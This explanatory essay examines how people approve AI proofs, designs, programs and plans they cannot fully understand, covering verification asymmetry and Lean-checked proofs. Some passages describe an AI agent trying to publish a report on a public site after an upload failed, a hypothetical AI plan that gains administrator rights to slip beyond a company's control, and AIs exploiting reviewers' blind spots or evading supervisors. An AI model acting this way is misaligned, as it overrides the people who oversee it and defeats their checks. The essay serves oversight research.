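# Human review of AI plans and designs that exceed reviewers' comprehension

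## How an AI's output can exceed its reviewer's comprehension

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce work that a person must accept or reject before it is used, such as mathematical proofs, computer programs, layouts for scientific instruments, candidate drugs, and plans of action. Traditionally, the reviewer could understand the work or pass it to a colleague who could, but this is becoming less common. A proof may run to millions of lines or rely on mathematics the reviewer never learned, and a search procedure may find a design that performs well for reasons nobody has worked out.

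This decision is part of human oversight, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, effective human oversight is a main way of reducing risk, and overseers are expected to interpret a system's outputs as well as override them. This assumes that reviewers can understand the outputs.

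Here, an output is whatever the AI submits for approval. Its rationale consists of the reasons it works, whether or not anyone can state them. The reviewer is the person with the authority to approve it. Comprehension is the reviewer's ability to say why the output works, how it could fail and what would change if someone altered it. Predicting the effect of a change is the most demanding of these, and it has a counterpart in the philosophy of science. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) cites a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without doing the exact calculation. Similarly, a baker who understands a bread recipe knows before baking that half the yeast means a slower rise.

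### The output and the model behind it

Understanding an output is different from understanding the model that produced it, and the models are opaque. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, because a model spreads what it represents across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Anyone with access can inspect every one of those numbers, but, as the philosopher of science Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, nobody can in general translate the arithmetic into intelligible statements about the subject at hand. Duede uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether its results justify a claim.

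Yet an opaque model can lead to a comprehensible result, as in Duede's example from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between certain geometric measurements of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a neural network to predict the signature from the measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three measurements that contributed most to the predictions and formulated a conjecture about them. The conjecture needs a proof, and understanding the network's inner workings would not make that proof any stronger. Duede concludes that opacity is a problem mainly when people treat the network's output itself as the finding.

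This helps reviewers only where somebody can build the second, human argument. A program or a plan of action usually goes into use as it stands, and the reviewer then has to assess the output itself.

### Volume, depth and missing rationale

Some AI outputs are too long for a reviewer to read in full. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, took 11 days to write a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Its argument is mostly familiar to specialists because it follows a simplified version of the 129-page proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, and someone who knows Lean can read any given line. But reading the whole proof at one second per line would take about 450 eight-hour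 days.

When an output is too long for a reviewer to read, more time or more readers can in principle solve the problem, but someone who has read every part may still not understand the whole. Duede reports a distinction that the philosopher Zerilli drew for AI models, and it also applies to their outputs: something can be intelligible, in that a person could decipher each relation inside it, yet unfathomable as a whole. In practice, reviewers rarely have the time to read everything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents, which carry out long sequences of steps on their own, generate actions and intermediate results faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

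Even a short output can be too deep for its reviewer to assess. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He believed the number grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)). In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the whole proof in about four pages. One of its nine authors, the Fields medallist W. T. Gowers, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

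Erdős's own construction used a square grid, whose points can be treated as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Gowers explains why it is natural to try richer number systems instead, but his comprehension stops at the detailed properties those systems must have, and he leaves these to somebody else. His co-authors could deal with them. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew some of the number theory involved, and Will Sawin, after reading it, found an easier version that uses one prime number instead of the many in the model's proof.

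Teaching therefore solves the problem of depth if teachers exist and have the time, but there may be few of them. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) discusses a disputed formal statement from a later batch of OpenAI results. The statement is 223 lines long, and the right person could read it in an afternoon, but that person must specialize in a branch of analysis called von Neumann algebras and also read Lean fluently. Kallel and El Louadi identify qualified readers as the scarce resource. An output can also be both long and deep. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) notes that mathematicians have yet to absorb the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

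Some AI reasoning may be beyond human understanding, however well it is taught. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent agent whose reasoning humans could not follow even with full access to it, and treats this as the expected case. The conclusion follows fairly directly from the paper's definition of the agent as one whose abilities far exceed any human's across a broad range of domains. The unit distance proof is not an example of such reasoning, because experts understood the model's argument and then improved it.

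When a design comes without its rationale, a reviewer can't find the reasons by reading or learning more, because they are not written down anywhere. The physicist Rana Adhikari and his team wanted a better layout for LIGO, the observatory that detects ripples in space-time by bouncing lasers along four-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes software that starts from a "universal interferometer", a very general arrangement of optical parts that contains a huge number of possible detectors as special cases. The software adjusts the arrangement's settings continuously in search of better detectors. The search yielded 50 layouts that outperform current next-generation designs.

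The procedure is well understood, but some of the designs it produced were hard to explain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says he would have called one design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The design clearly had merit, but his team spent months working out why. The software had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before reaching the detector. The physicists concluded that the ring probably exploits a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had identified decades earlier. Adhikari estimates the gain in sensitivity at 10 to 15%.

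Unlike the knot theorists, who got a clear conjecture from an opaque model, Adhikari's team understood the procedure but not the design. Studying the drawing for longer would not have helped much, and there was no expert to ask, so the team had to do research. Research can fail, and in this case it led only to a probable answer. It can also take time that a reviewer with a deadline cannot count on having. Krenn and Champion say that it usually takes weeks to understand the physics of one of the computer-designed experiments that Krenn's group produces.

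### Legibility, explainability and comprehension

A reviewer who cannot comprehend an output may still be able to tell whether it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) distinguishes the legibility of an output from the explainability of a model, although both are commonly described as "clear reasoning". An explanation describes how the model reasoned, whether well or badly. Legibility lets a reader verify whether a solution is correct without considering how the model arrived at it. An output is legible to people if they accept it when it is correct and similar-looking incorrect outputs do not fool them.

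Checkability is formally defined by two conditions on a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1 estimating whether it is correct. A score of 1 counts as acceptance and 0 as rejection. Completeness requires that, for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness requires that no prover from the same family of models, including a deceptive one, can get an incorrect solution accepted. In symbols, v(x, π′(x)) = 0 for every such prover π′ and every problem x that π′ gets wrong. Kirchner and colleagues do not expect people or neural networks to meet either condition perfectly, so their experiments measure approximations. They find that training a model for checkability reduces its accuracy somewhat.

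Legibility (whether a reader can check an output) and explainability (whether a reader can learn how it was produced) can each occur without the other. A reader who is told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the factors were found. If a sales forecast is described as the average of the last five years' sales, the reader knows how it was calculated but has no assurance that next year's sales will match it.

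Comprehension is distinct from both. Someone who sees Lean accept a proof can know that the theorem holds without knowing why, which is legibility without comprehension. Adhikari's team came to understand the extra ring through physics and did not need to retrace the software's search. Their kind of knowledge seems more useful for approving a design, since a record of the search would not show how the ring might fail.

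### Approval without comprehension

Lumbroso (2026), writing about software in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that if a rule only asks a person to accept or reject an output, someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it. Their approval looks the same as an informed one. Lumbroso objects to approving something whose grounds nobody could retrieve if they tried, but not to quick approvals as such, since a one-word yes can follow real deliberation.

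Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the commands they review in the manual mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions in which one approval request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

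Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Still, 13.6% is very low. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so the testers presumably could have understood them but weren't paying enough attention. A reviewer who can't understand an output is worse off, because paying closer attention would not reveal the danger.

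Lumbroso would require an agent to state what would have reversed each consequential choice, in a form that a third party can test. Suppose an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That report gives no explanation the reviewer can test. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a component the project had removed, the reviewer can check whether that is true. Lumbroso acknowledges that the agent might have invented its reason, but a check can expose an invented reason. The reviewer therefore gets some idea of what would have changed the agent's choice, which is part of what understanding the work would have provided.

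### Two questions

A reviewer needs to know whether an AI's output does its task and whether it does anything disastrous. Reviewers may be tempted to assume that an output that does its task will do nothing disastrous, especially under outcome-only review, where they approve outputs based on measured results without judging the rationale.

A trial can show that a drug works without revealing the harm it causes. To test a sleeping pill, researchers give it to some patients and a dummy pill to others, and compare how they sleep. Thalidomide, which went on sale as a sedative in 1957, did help people sleep, but it also caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. A sleep trial in other adults, however large and careful, would not have found this, because the harm was to people outside the trial and researchers weren't measuring it.

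The two questions call for different evidence. To show that a drug helps people sleep, researchers test for one effect, chosen in advance, under conditions they control. To show that it does nothing terrible, they would have to rule out terrible effects of every kind, in everyone who takes the drug, under all the conditions in which they take it. No number of good cases can prove this, although a single bad case can disprove it. A trial can miss even a harm that researchers have thought to look for. If a side effect strikes 3 patients in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), yet the drug would injure about 3,000 people in a million users.

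AI agents already produce small cases of the same kind. In one that Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, a reviewer who checked only whether the report was available to its readers would have seen no problem.

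How much a reviewer can tell about an output's safety from whether it does its task depends on the output. A proof in a file can do little harm beyond being wrong, so checking that it is correct is nearly enough. A program with access to a company's records needs further checks, because it can do exactly what its users asked for and also much that they didn't.

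## Checking an answer without understanding how it was found

People often judge work they could not have produced. A diner who can't cook can still tell that the soup is burnt. Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to supervise AIs more capable than themselves in this way. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that if AI systems generate most alignment research, people can concentrate on evaluating it, which he considers a lot easier. John Wentworth, a more doubtful alignment researcher, suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Paul Christiano, a prominent figure in the field, holds the stronger view that checking solutions is generally easy. If that were true, people could delegate almost any kind of work.

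Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. For many tasks, it takes less skill and effort to judge finished work than to produce it.
2. This remains true when the producer is an AI more capable than the reviewer.
3. Reviewers have time to check the work and can reject whatever fails.
4. Work that passes the check is seldom seriously harmful.

So people can safely use the work of AIs more capable than themselves.

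Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives the example of Sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, since a puzzle can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. He also lists tasks where checking is as hard as producing an answer, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand can make checking easier.

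Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works properly. The example supports the claim that checking is easy, but only for the site's intended functions, such as loading photos, because a layperson can't see whether the site leaks passwords.

The advantage may disappear when the AI is more capable than its reviewer, depending largely on the kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He would use that research to help safely automate more conceptual research.

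Reviewers also need enough time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that the supply of AI labour grows with computing power, while the supply of human oversight does not. If checking a report takes a tenth of the effort of writing it, and an AI writes a hundred times as many reports as the staff used to, checking them all takes ten times the labour the staff spent on writing. Other AIs could do the checking, but if they share the first AI's blind spots, measured quality can hold steady while real quality falls.

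### Certificates

Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than finding. NP is the class of all types of yes-or-no question for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of extra material that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer quickly. If the question is whether a Sudoku has a solution, the filled-in grid is the certificate. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For a question 100 symbols long, the cube is a million steps, whereas trying every combination of 100 binary choices would take about 10^30.

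The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P. John D. Cook warns in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that such short descriptions leave out some subtleties. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. As of 29 November 2026, the online tracker *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026) reported only rumours of a proof that they are equal.

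Suppose an AI reports that 10,403 is the product of exactly two primes. Without help, a reviewer might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until reaching the 26th prime, 101, which divides it evenly. If the AI provides the factors 101 and 103, the reviewer only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime. Confirming that takes four divisions each, by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because every composite number below 121 is divisible by one of those.

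For 10,403 the certificate saves a few minutes, but for very large numbers it can save centuries of computing. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* reports that factoring the 250-digit RSA-250 took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors and test that each is prime in less than a second. It can also quickly tell that a 250-digit number is not prime without finding any factor. But nobody has published a fast way to tell whether such a number has exactly two prime factors or more than two without finding them.

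A reviewer can check the factors of a number without knowing how they were found. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits on the social network X with the words "divides RSA-260". Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reports that Lu's only explanation, perhaps a joke, was that he had used pencil and paper. According to kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, graphics processors and AI agents had helped. The account of the method changed, but anyone could confirm the factor with one division. Later that month Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gave the two 135-digit factors of a larger number, which he had found with Claude. He did not describe the method, but readers can still check the result.

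Many people wanted to know whether encryption was still safe, but they couldn't tell from the factors. RSA encryption relies on factoring being hard, and one factored number doesn't show whether someone has a faster method that would work on the longer keys in use. To judge that, people need to know how the factors were found. RSA-896 is 896 binary digits long, and in November Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 or more binary digits remained secure.

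The belief that factoring is hard is well tested but unproven, and factoring could be easy even if P and NP differ. In December, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new discovery that threatens encryption algorithms in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, notes that the agency declined to name the algorithms. If someone found a fast way to factor, finding factors would become easy, as checking them already is.

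### The halting example

Wentworth thinks people read too much into NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The claim that checking is easier than finding for problems in NP therefore covers only problems that are easy to check by definition, which he says makes it less impressive.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no procedure can correctly report, for every program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that gives its own text to the checker, loops forever if the verdict is "halts", and stops if the verdict is "never halts". Either verdict would be wrong.

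Hard cases do not have to be so contrived. A few lines of code can try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, and stop if they find one where a^n + b^n = c^n. Deciding whether this program ever halts means deciding whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. In NP, the reviewer gets a solution to a fixed problem, whereas in his example the reviewer gets an object with no supporting material and has to say whether it has a certain property. One commenter offers a simpler case. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to learn that it has exactly two prime factors. Both comparisons are sound, and a reviewer of AI outputs could face either situation, depending largely on whether the AI supplies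 a certificate.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given nontrivial property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues along these lines that a supervisor from a strictly weaker class of programs than the AI it audits can inspect only a bounded part of the AI's behaviour, and that the AI can evade the supervisor. But results like Rice's concern checkers that must give a verdict on every program, and engineers can build systems with verification in mind. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to an earlier paper of this kind, denies that such results rule out designing complex AI systems without unintended consequences.

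### Sending work back

The main critic in the comments under Wentworth's post says that people's confidence in checking comes from ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. The critic compares the halting example to an order for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Certifying a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but a twelve-inch pile is easy to make, so the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back.

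Another commenter would require whoever submits the program to prove that it halts, and would let the reviewer send back any proof that is too hard to check. In many cases, an upper limit on the number of steps would be enough. If the submitter states that the program stops within 5,000 steps, the reviewer can check by running it for 5,000 steps.

Some software already works this way. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core, where an endless loop could freeze the machine. Linux checks each program first and rejects any that it can't confirm to be safe. For years it rejected all programs with loops, including the many whose loops would have ended. In a discussion of relaxing this rule, farnz (2018), a reader of the news site LWN, suggested in *Halting problem* that each program could carry its own simple proof, so Linux would only have to check it. A reader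 of Wentworth's post notes that websites have a similar policy for visitors' comments. Even harmless web code is hard to verify as safe, so many sites accept only a simpler notation in which harm is much easier to rule out.

Rules like these are compatible with Rice's theorem. A checker that rejects any program it can't classify can avoid ever accepting a bad one, but it will also reject some good ones.

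Unlike the rule "no loops", however, a person's impression that a program obviously halts is not exact. A reply defending the post argues that checking becomes hard when an adversary looks for whatever fools the reviewer. Such an adversary would submit a program that seems obviously to halt but doesn't, rather than a borderline pile of sand. The critic accepts that somebody could write such a program, but expects that somebody else could point out the trick.

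Sending work back also gives an adversary more attempts. If each flawed version has an independent 1% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An AI can learn to exploit reviewers' mistakes without intending to. If its developers train it on reviewers' verdicts, the training rewards whatever reviewers accept, including faults they fail to notice.

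### One flaw, or none

The critic's usefulness depends heavily on flaws being easy to confirm. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, because an attacker can hide one in a single place while a defender has to examine the whole program. But once somebody correctly reports a hole, confirming it is quite easy, and AI systems can do the searching. Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people would struggle to evaluate an entire codebase written by a language model, but that if a second model points out a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

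In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method broke down. Other mathematicians could then confirm the flaw by working through that one map. The flaw had survived for eleven years even though Kempe had not been trying to deceive anyone.

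The critic asks for an example of a flaw that stays hard to confirm even after somebody points it out. Someone defending the post replies that people would mostly fail to recognize such flaws, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. The defender adds that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that a lawyer can expose a hole in the other side's case without the jurors being able to tell. Another reader is unconvinced, since juries may also be unreliable because jurors misunderstand or ignore their instructions.

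The critic suggests investigating by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. The critic also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly easily once somebody pointed them out. The critic seems to be right about software, because someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in, even to a reviewer who can't follow the attacker's reasoning.

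A reviewer deciding whether to approve a program needs to know whether any faults remain. One commenter expects a routine in which an AI reports a fault, people fix it, and the AI looks again. When the reports stop, there may be no faults left, or only ones that the AI can't find or won't report. Fixing one fault can also worsen another. For example, it is easy to design a medical test with no false positives, or one with no false negatives, but much harder to design one that avoids both.

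Oversight by debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge, has a related weakness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that debate assumes one of the AIs is truthful, when oversight matters most if people don't know whether they can trust any of them. Interactive proofs, in which the checker questions an AI it doesn't trust, can avoid that assumption, but existing versions require much more work from the checker.

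In the earlier reply, the post's defender had argued that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence. The critic responds that nobody would be competent to write one either, and that reviewers don't need to catch everything, because a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation. That is reasonable where people can absorb a few mistakes and the threat of being caught discourages cheating, but it is much less reassuring where a single miss could be disastrous.

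Much of the disagreement stems from a logical asymmetry. One bad case proves that a program has a flaw, but no number of good cases proves that it has none. Similarly, if a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but no amount of running will show that a program never halts.

The counterpart of NP is co-NP, the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. Whether a program behaves properly on every input up to a fixed length is typically such a question, because an input on which it fails proves the "no". Most computer scientists believe that some questions in co-NP have no short certificates for "yes".

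Still, some claims that something is absent are easy to check. A reviewer can confirm that 10,403 has no factor from 2 to 100 without testing all 99 numbers, because 10,403 is 101 × 103, both of those are prime, and a whole number has only one factorization into primes. Similarly, a formal proof can show that a program lacks a particular kind of error without a reviewer having to test every case.

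### A suspect program and a suspect plan

Suppose an AI writes a payment-processing program for a bank, and the program handles every payment correctly except those with one particular 64-digit binary reference number, which it sends elsewhere. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such numbers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of finding the right one. Yet a reviewer who learns the number can confirm the fault with a single test payment.

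Reading the code may work better than testing, since the number could be visible there. The author could disguise it by storing only a scrambled version, made with a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The reviewer then couldn't tell which payment triggers the odd behaviour, but could still send the program back because it contains a special case that nobody can explain and that has no obvious use in a payment program.

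That policy is less effective against a fault that looks like ordinary code, such as a rounding rule that goes wrong in rare cases. To rule out such faults, the bank would need a proof that covers every input. Such a proof is at least conceivable for a program, because the code determines what the program does with each payment and the bank can state fairly exactly what the program should do.

A plan is harder to check. Suppose an AI proposes to reorganize a company's computer systems in forty steps, one of which gives the AI administrator rights so that it can make repairs at night. A manager suspects that the real purpose is to put the AI beyond the company's control. A commenter under Wentworth's post considers suspicions like this and says that whether a plan is free of hidden coded messages is more like a co-NP question, because even when there is no message, the plan alone doesn't make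 that easy to verify. Whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE, a class that contains both NP and co-NP and is probably larger. Many questions about who can force a win in a game are in PSPACE, because a winning strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make at each turn.

Anyone who found the fault in the bank's case could prove it, but the manager's suspicion is hard to prove even if it is correct. If someone points out that the plan includes administrator rights, the manager can confirm this in a minute, but an AI that only wanted to make repairs might request the same rights. A demonstration would not help either, because it would mean letting the AI take control.

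The manager can still send the plan back and ask for a version in which a person grants access for each repair. They can also list other powers the AI must not have and check each of the forty steps for them. This is much easier than working out the plan's purpose, but it only covers powers the manager thought to list. If the AI could gain control through steps that look harmless, the revised plan could pass the check and still do what the manager feared.

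## Machine-checked proofs: reading the claim but not the argument

In mathematics, people can now be very confident of a result even though nobody has followed the whole argument for it. The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which for a number s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number (a + bi, with real part a) except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

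On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave the paper's length, more than 250,000 pages, as the reason for not releasing it. He later said that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. At two minutes a page, reading 60,000 pages would take 250 eight-hour days.

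The next day, in a joint statement titled *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Nobody could have read 17 million lines overnight, so the communities relied on four checks set out eight days before the release in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean among mathematicians.

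### The four checks

Lean keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof, and a person has to read the statement to check that it means what mathematicians intend. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a short definition that specialists had vetted. In words, the definition is that if ζ(s) = 0 for some complex number s other than 1 and the negative even numbers, then s has real part ½. Because the definition came from Mathlib, Alpöge and Claude could not choose a version that was easier to prove.

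Even a definition this short leaves room for mistakes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works out what happens when each clause is missing. Without the exclusion of negative even numbers, s = −2 is a counterexample and the statement is false. The definition also excludes s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it lacked this exclusion, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The omission was harmless because the assigned value is not zero. If it had been, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and Lean's "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

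The code also has to compile, which means Lean can process every file without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did. Unread code can in theory delete the files of whoever compiles it, so Buzzard uses an isolated environment called a sandbox. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

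Code that compiles without errors proves something, but that might not be the Riemann hypothesis. An author could give a familiar name to an easier statement somewhere in the 17 million lines, or add the conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. To rule out a switched statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matches the one in that file. Sutherland also had Lean list every axiom that the theorem depends on, and found only the three standard ones (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

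Finally, several checkers have to accept the proof itself. They worked from an exported file of about 62 gigabytes containing the raw proof and no executable code. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did checkers other people had written in other programming languages. According to Sutherland, one called nanoda took 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. This was the cautious response, since a checker that guesses about unfamiliar material could accept a false step.

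Nobody read the argument before approving the proof. The people who certified it had only 24 lines to read, including the list of axioms, according to Artificial Wasteland. Some of those lines deserve a closer look than the Mathlib definition, because the release also proves similar results about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and supplies its own statements of those results. Two of these statements would be false if one "less than" sign became "less than or equal to". The 24 lines also depend on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, the zeta function and much else, which mathematicians had already examined and used.

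### Misstated theorems

Computers can do everything in these checks except decide whether the statement is the intended one. If the specification is wrong, the code can compile, match the separate file and pass every kernel while proving the wrong thing.

As an example, Buzzard gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which amounts to "for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n." The code compiles and looks right at first glance, but the statement is false because ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It should have required a, b and c to be positive. For its own Fermat proof, Anthropic used a comparison tool to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's version.

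People would quickly notice Buzzard's error, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to require that a, b and c are positive, but mistakenly also requires that c is no larger than a. Then c^n ≤ a^n < a^n + b^n, so a^n + b^n can never equal c^n, and the proof takes one line. Every kernel would correctly accept it. Someone who looked only at the theorem's name would think they had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

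A statement can also be too long for anyone to read carefully. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Reading those lines at one minute each would take more than 90 hours, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

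Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and the system couldn't have proved it. It is weaker evidence against a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, since that would make completeness easier to prove.

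Sometimes the Lean code states a different result from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formal proofs were finished. Still, a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

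Authors can overstate what a machine-checked proof establishes even with no deadline and no incentive to deceive. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's own articles. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements in the articles were stronger than what the files prove.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper that people read. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If so, the Lean theorem can still be true, but mathematicians who study the paper are not reading the argument that the kernel checked, and a mistake in the paper would not have stopped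 the Lean code from compiling.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the results based on Rice's theorem, this result concerns methods that must work on every possible text. A number theorist can still compare one short definition with the Riemann hypothesis, but the result is a reason to doubt that AI can take over such comparisons entirely.

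### Bugs in the checkers

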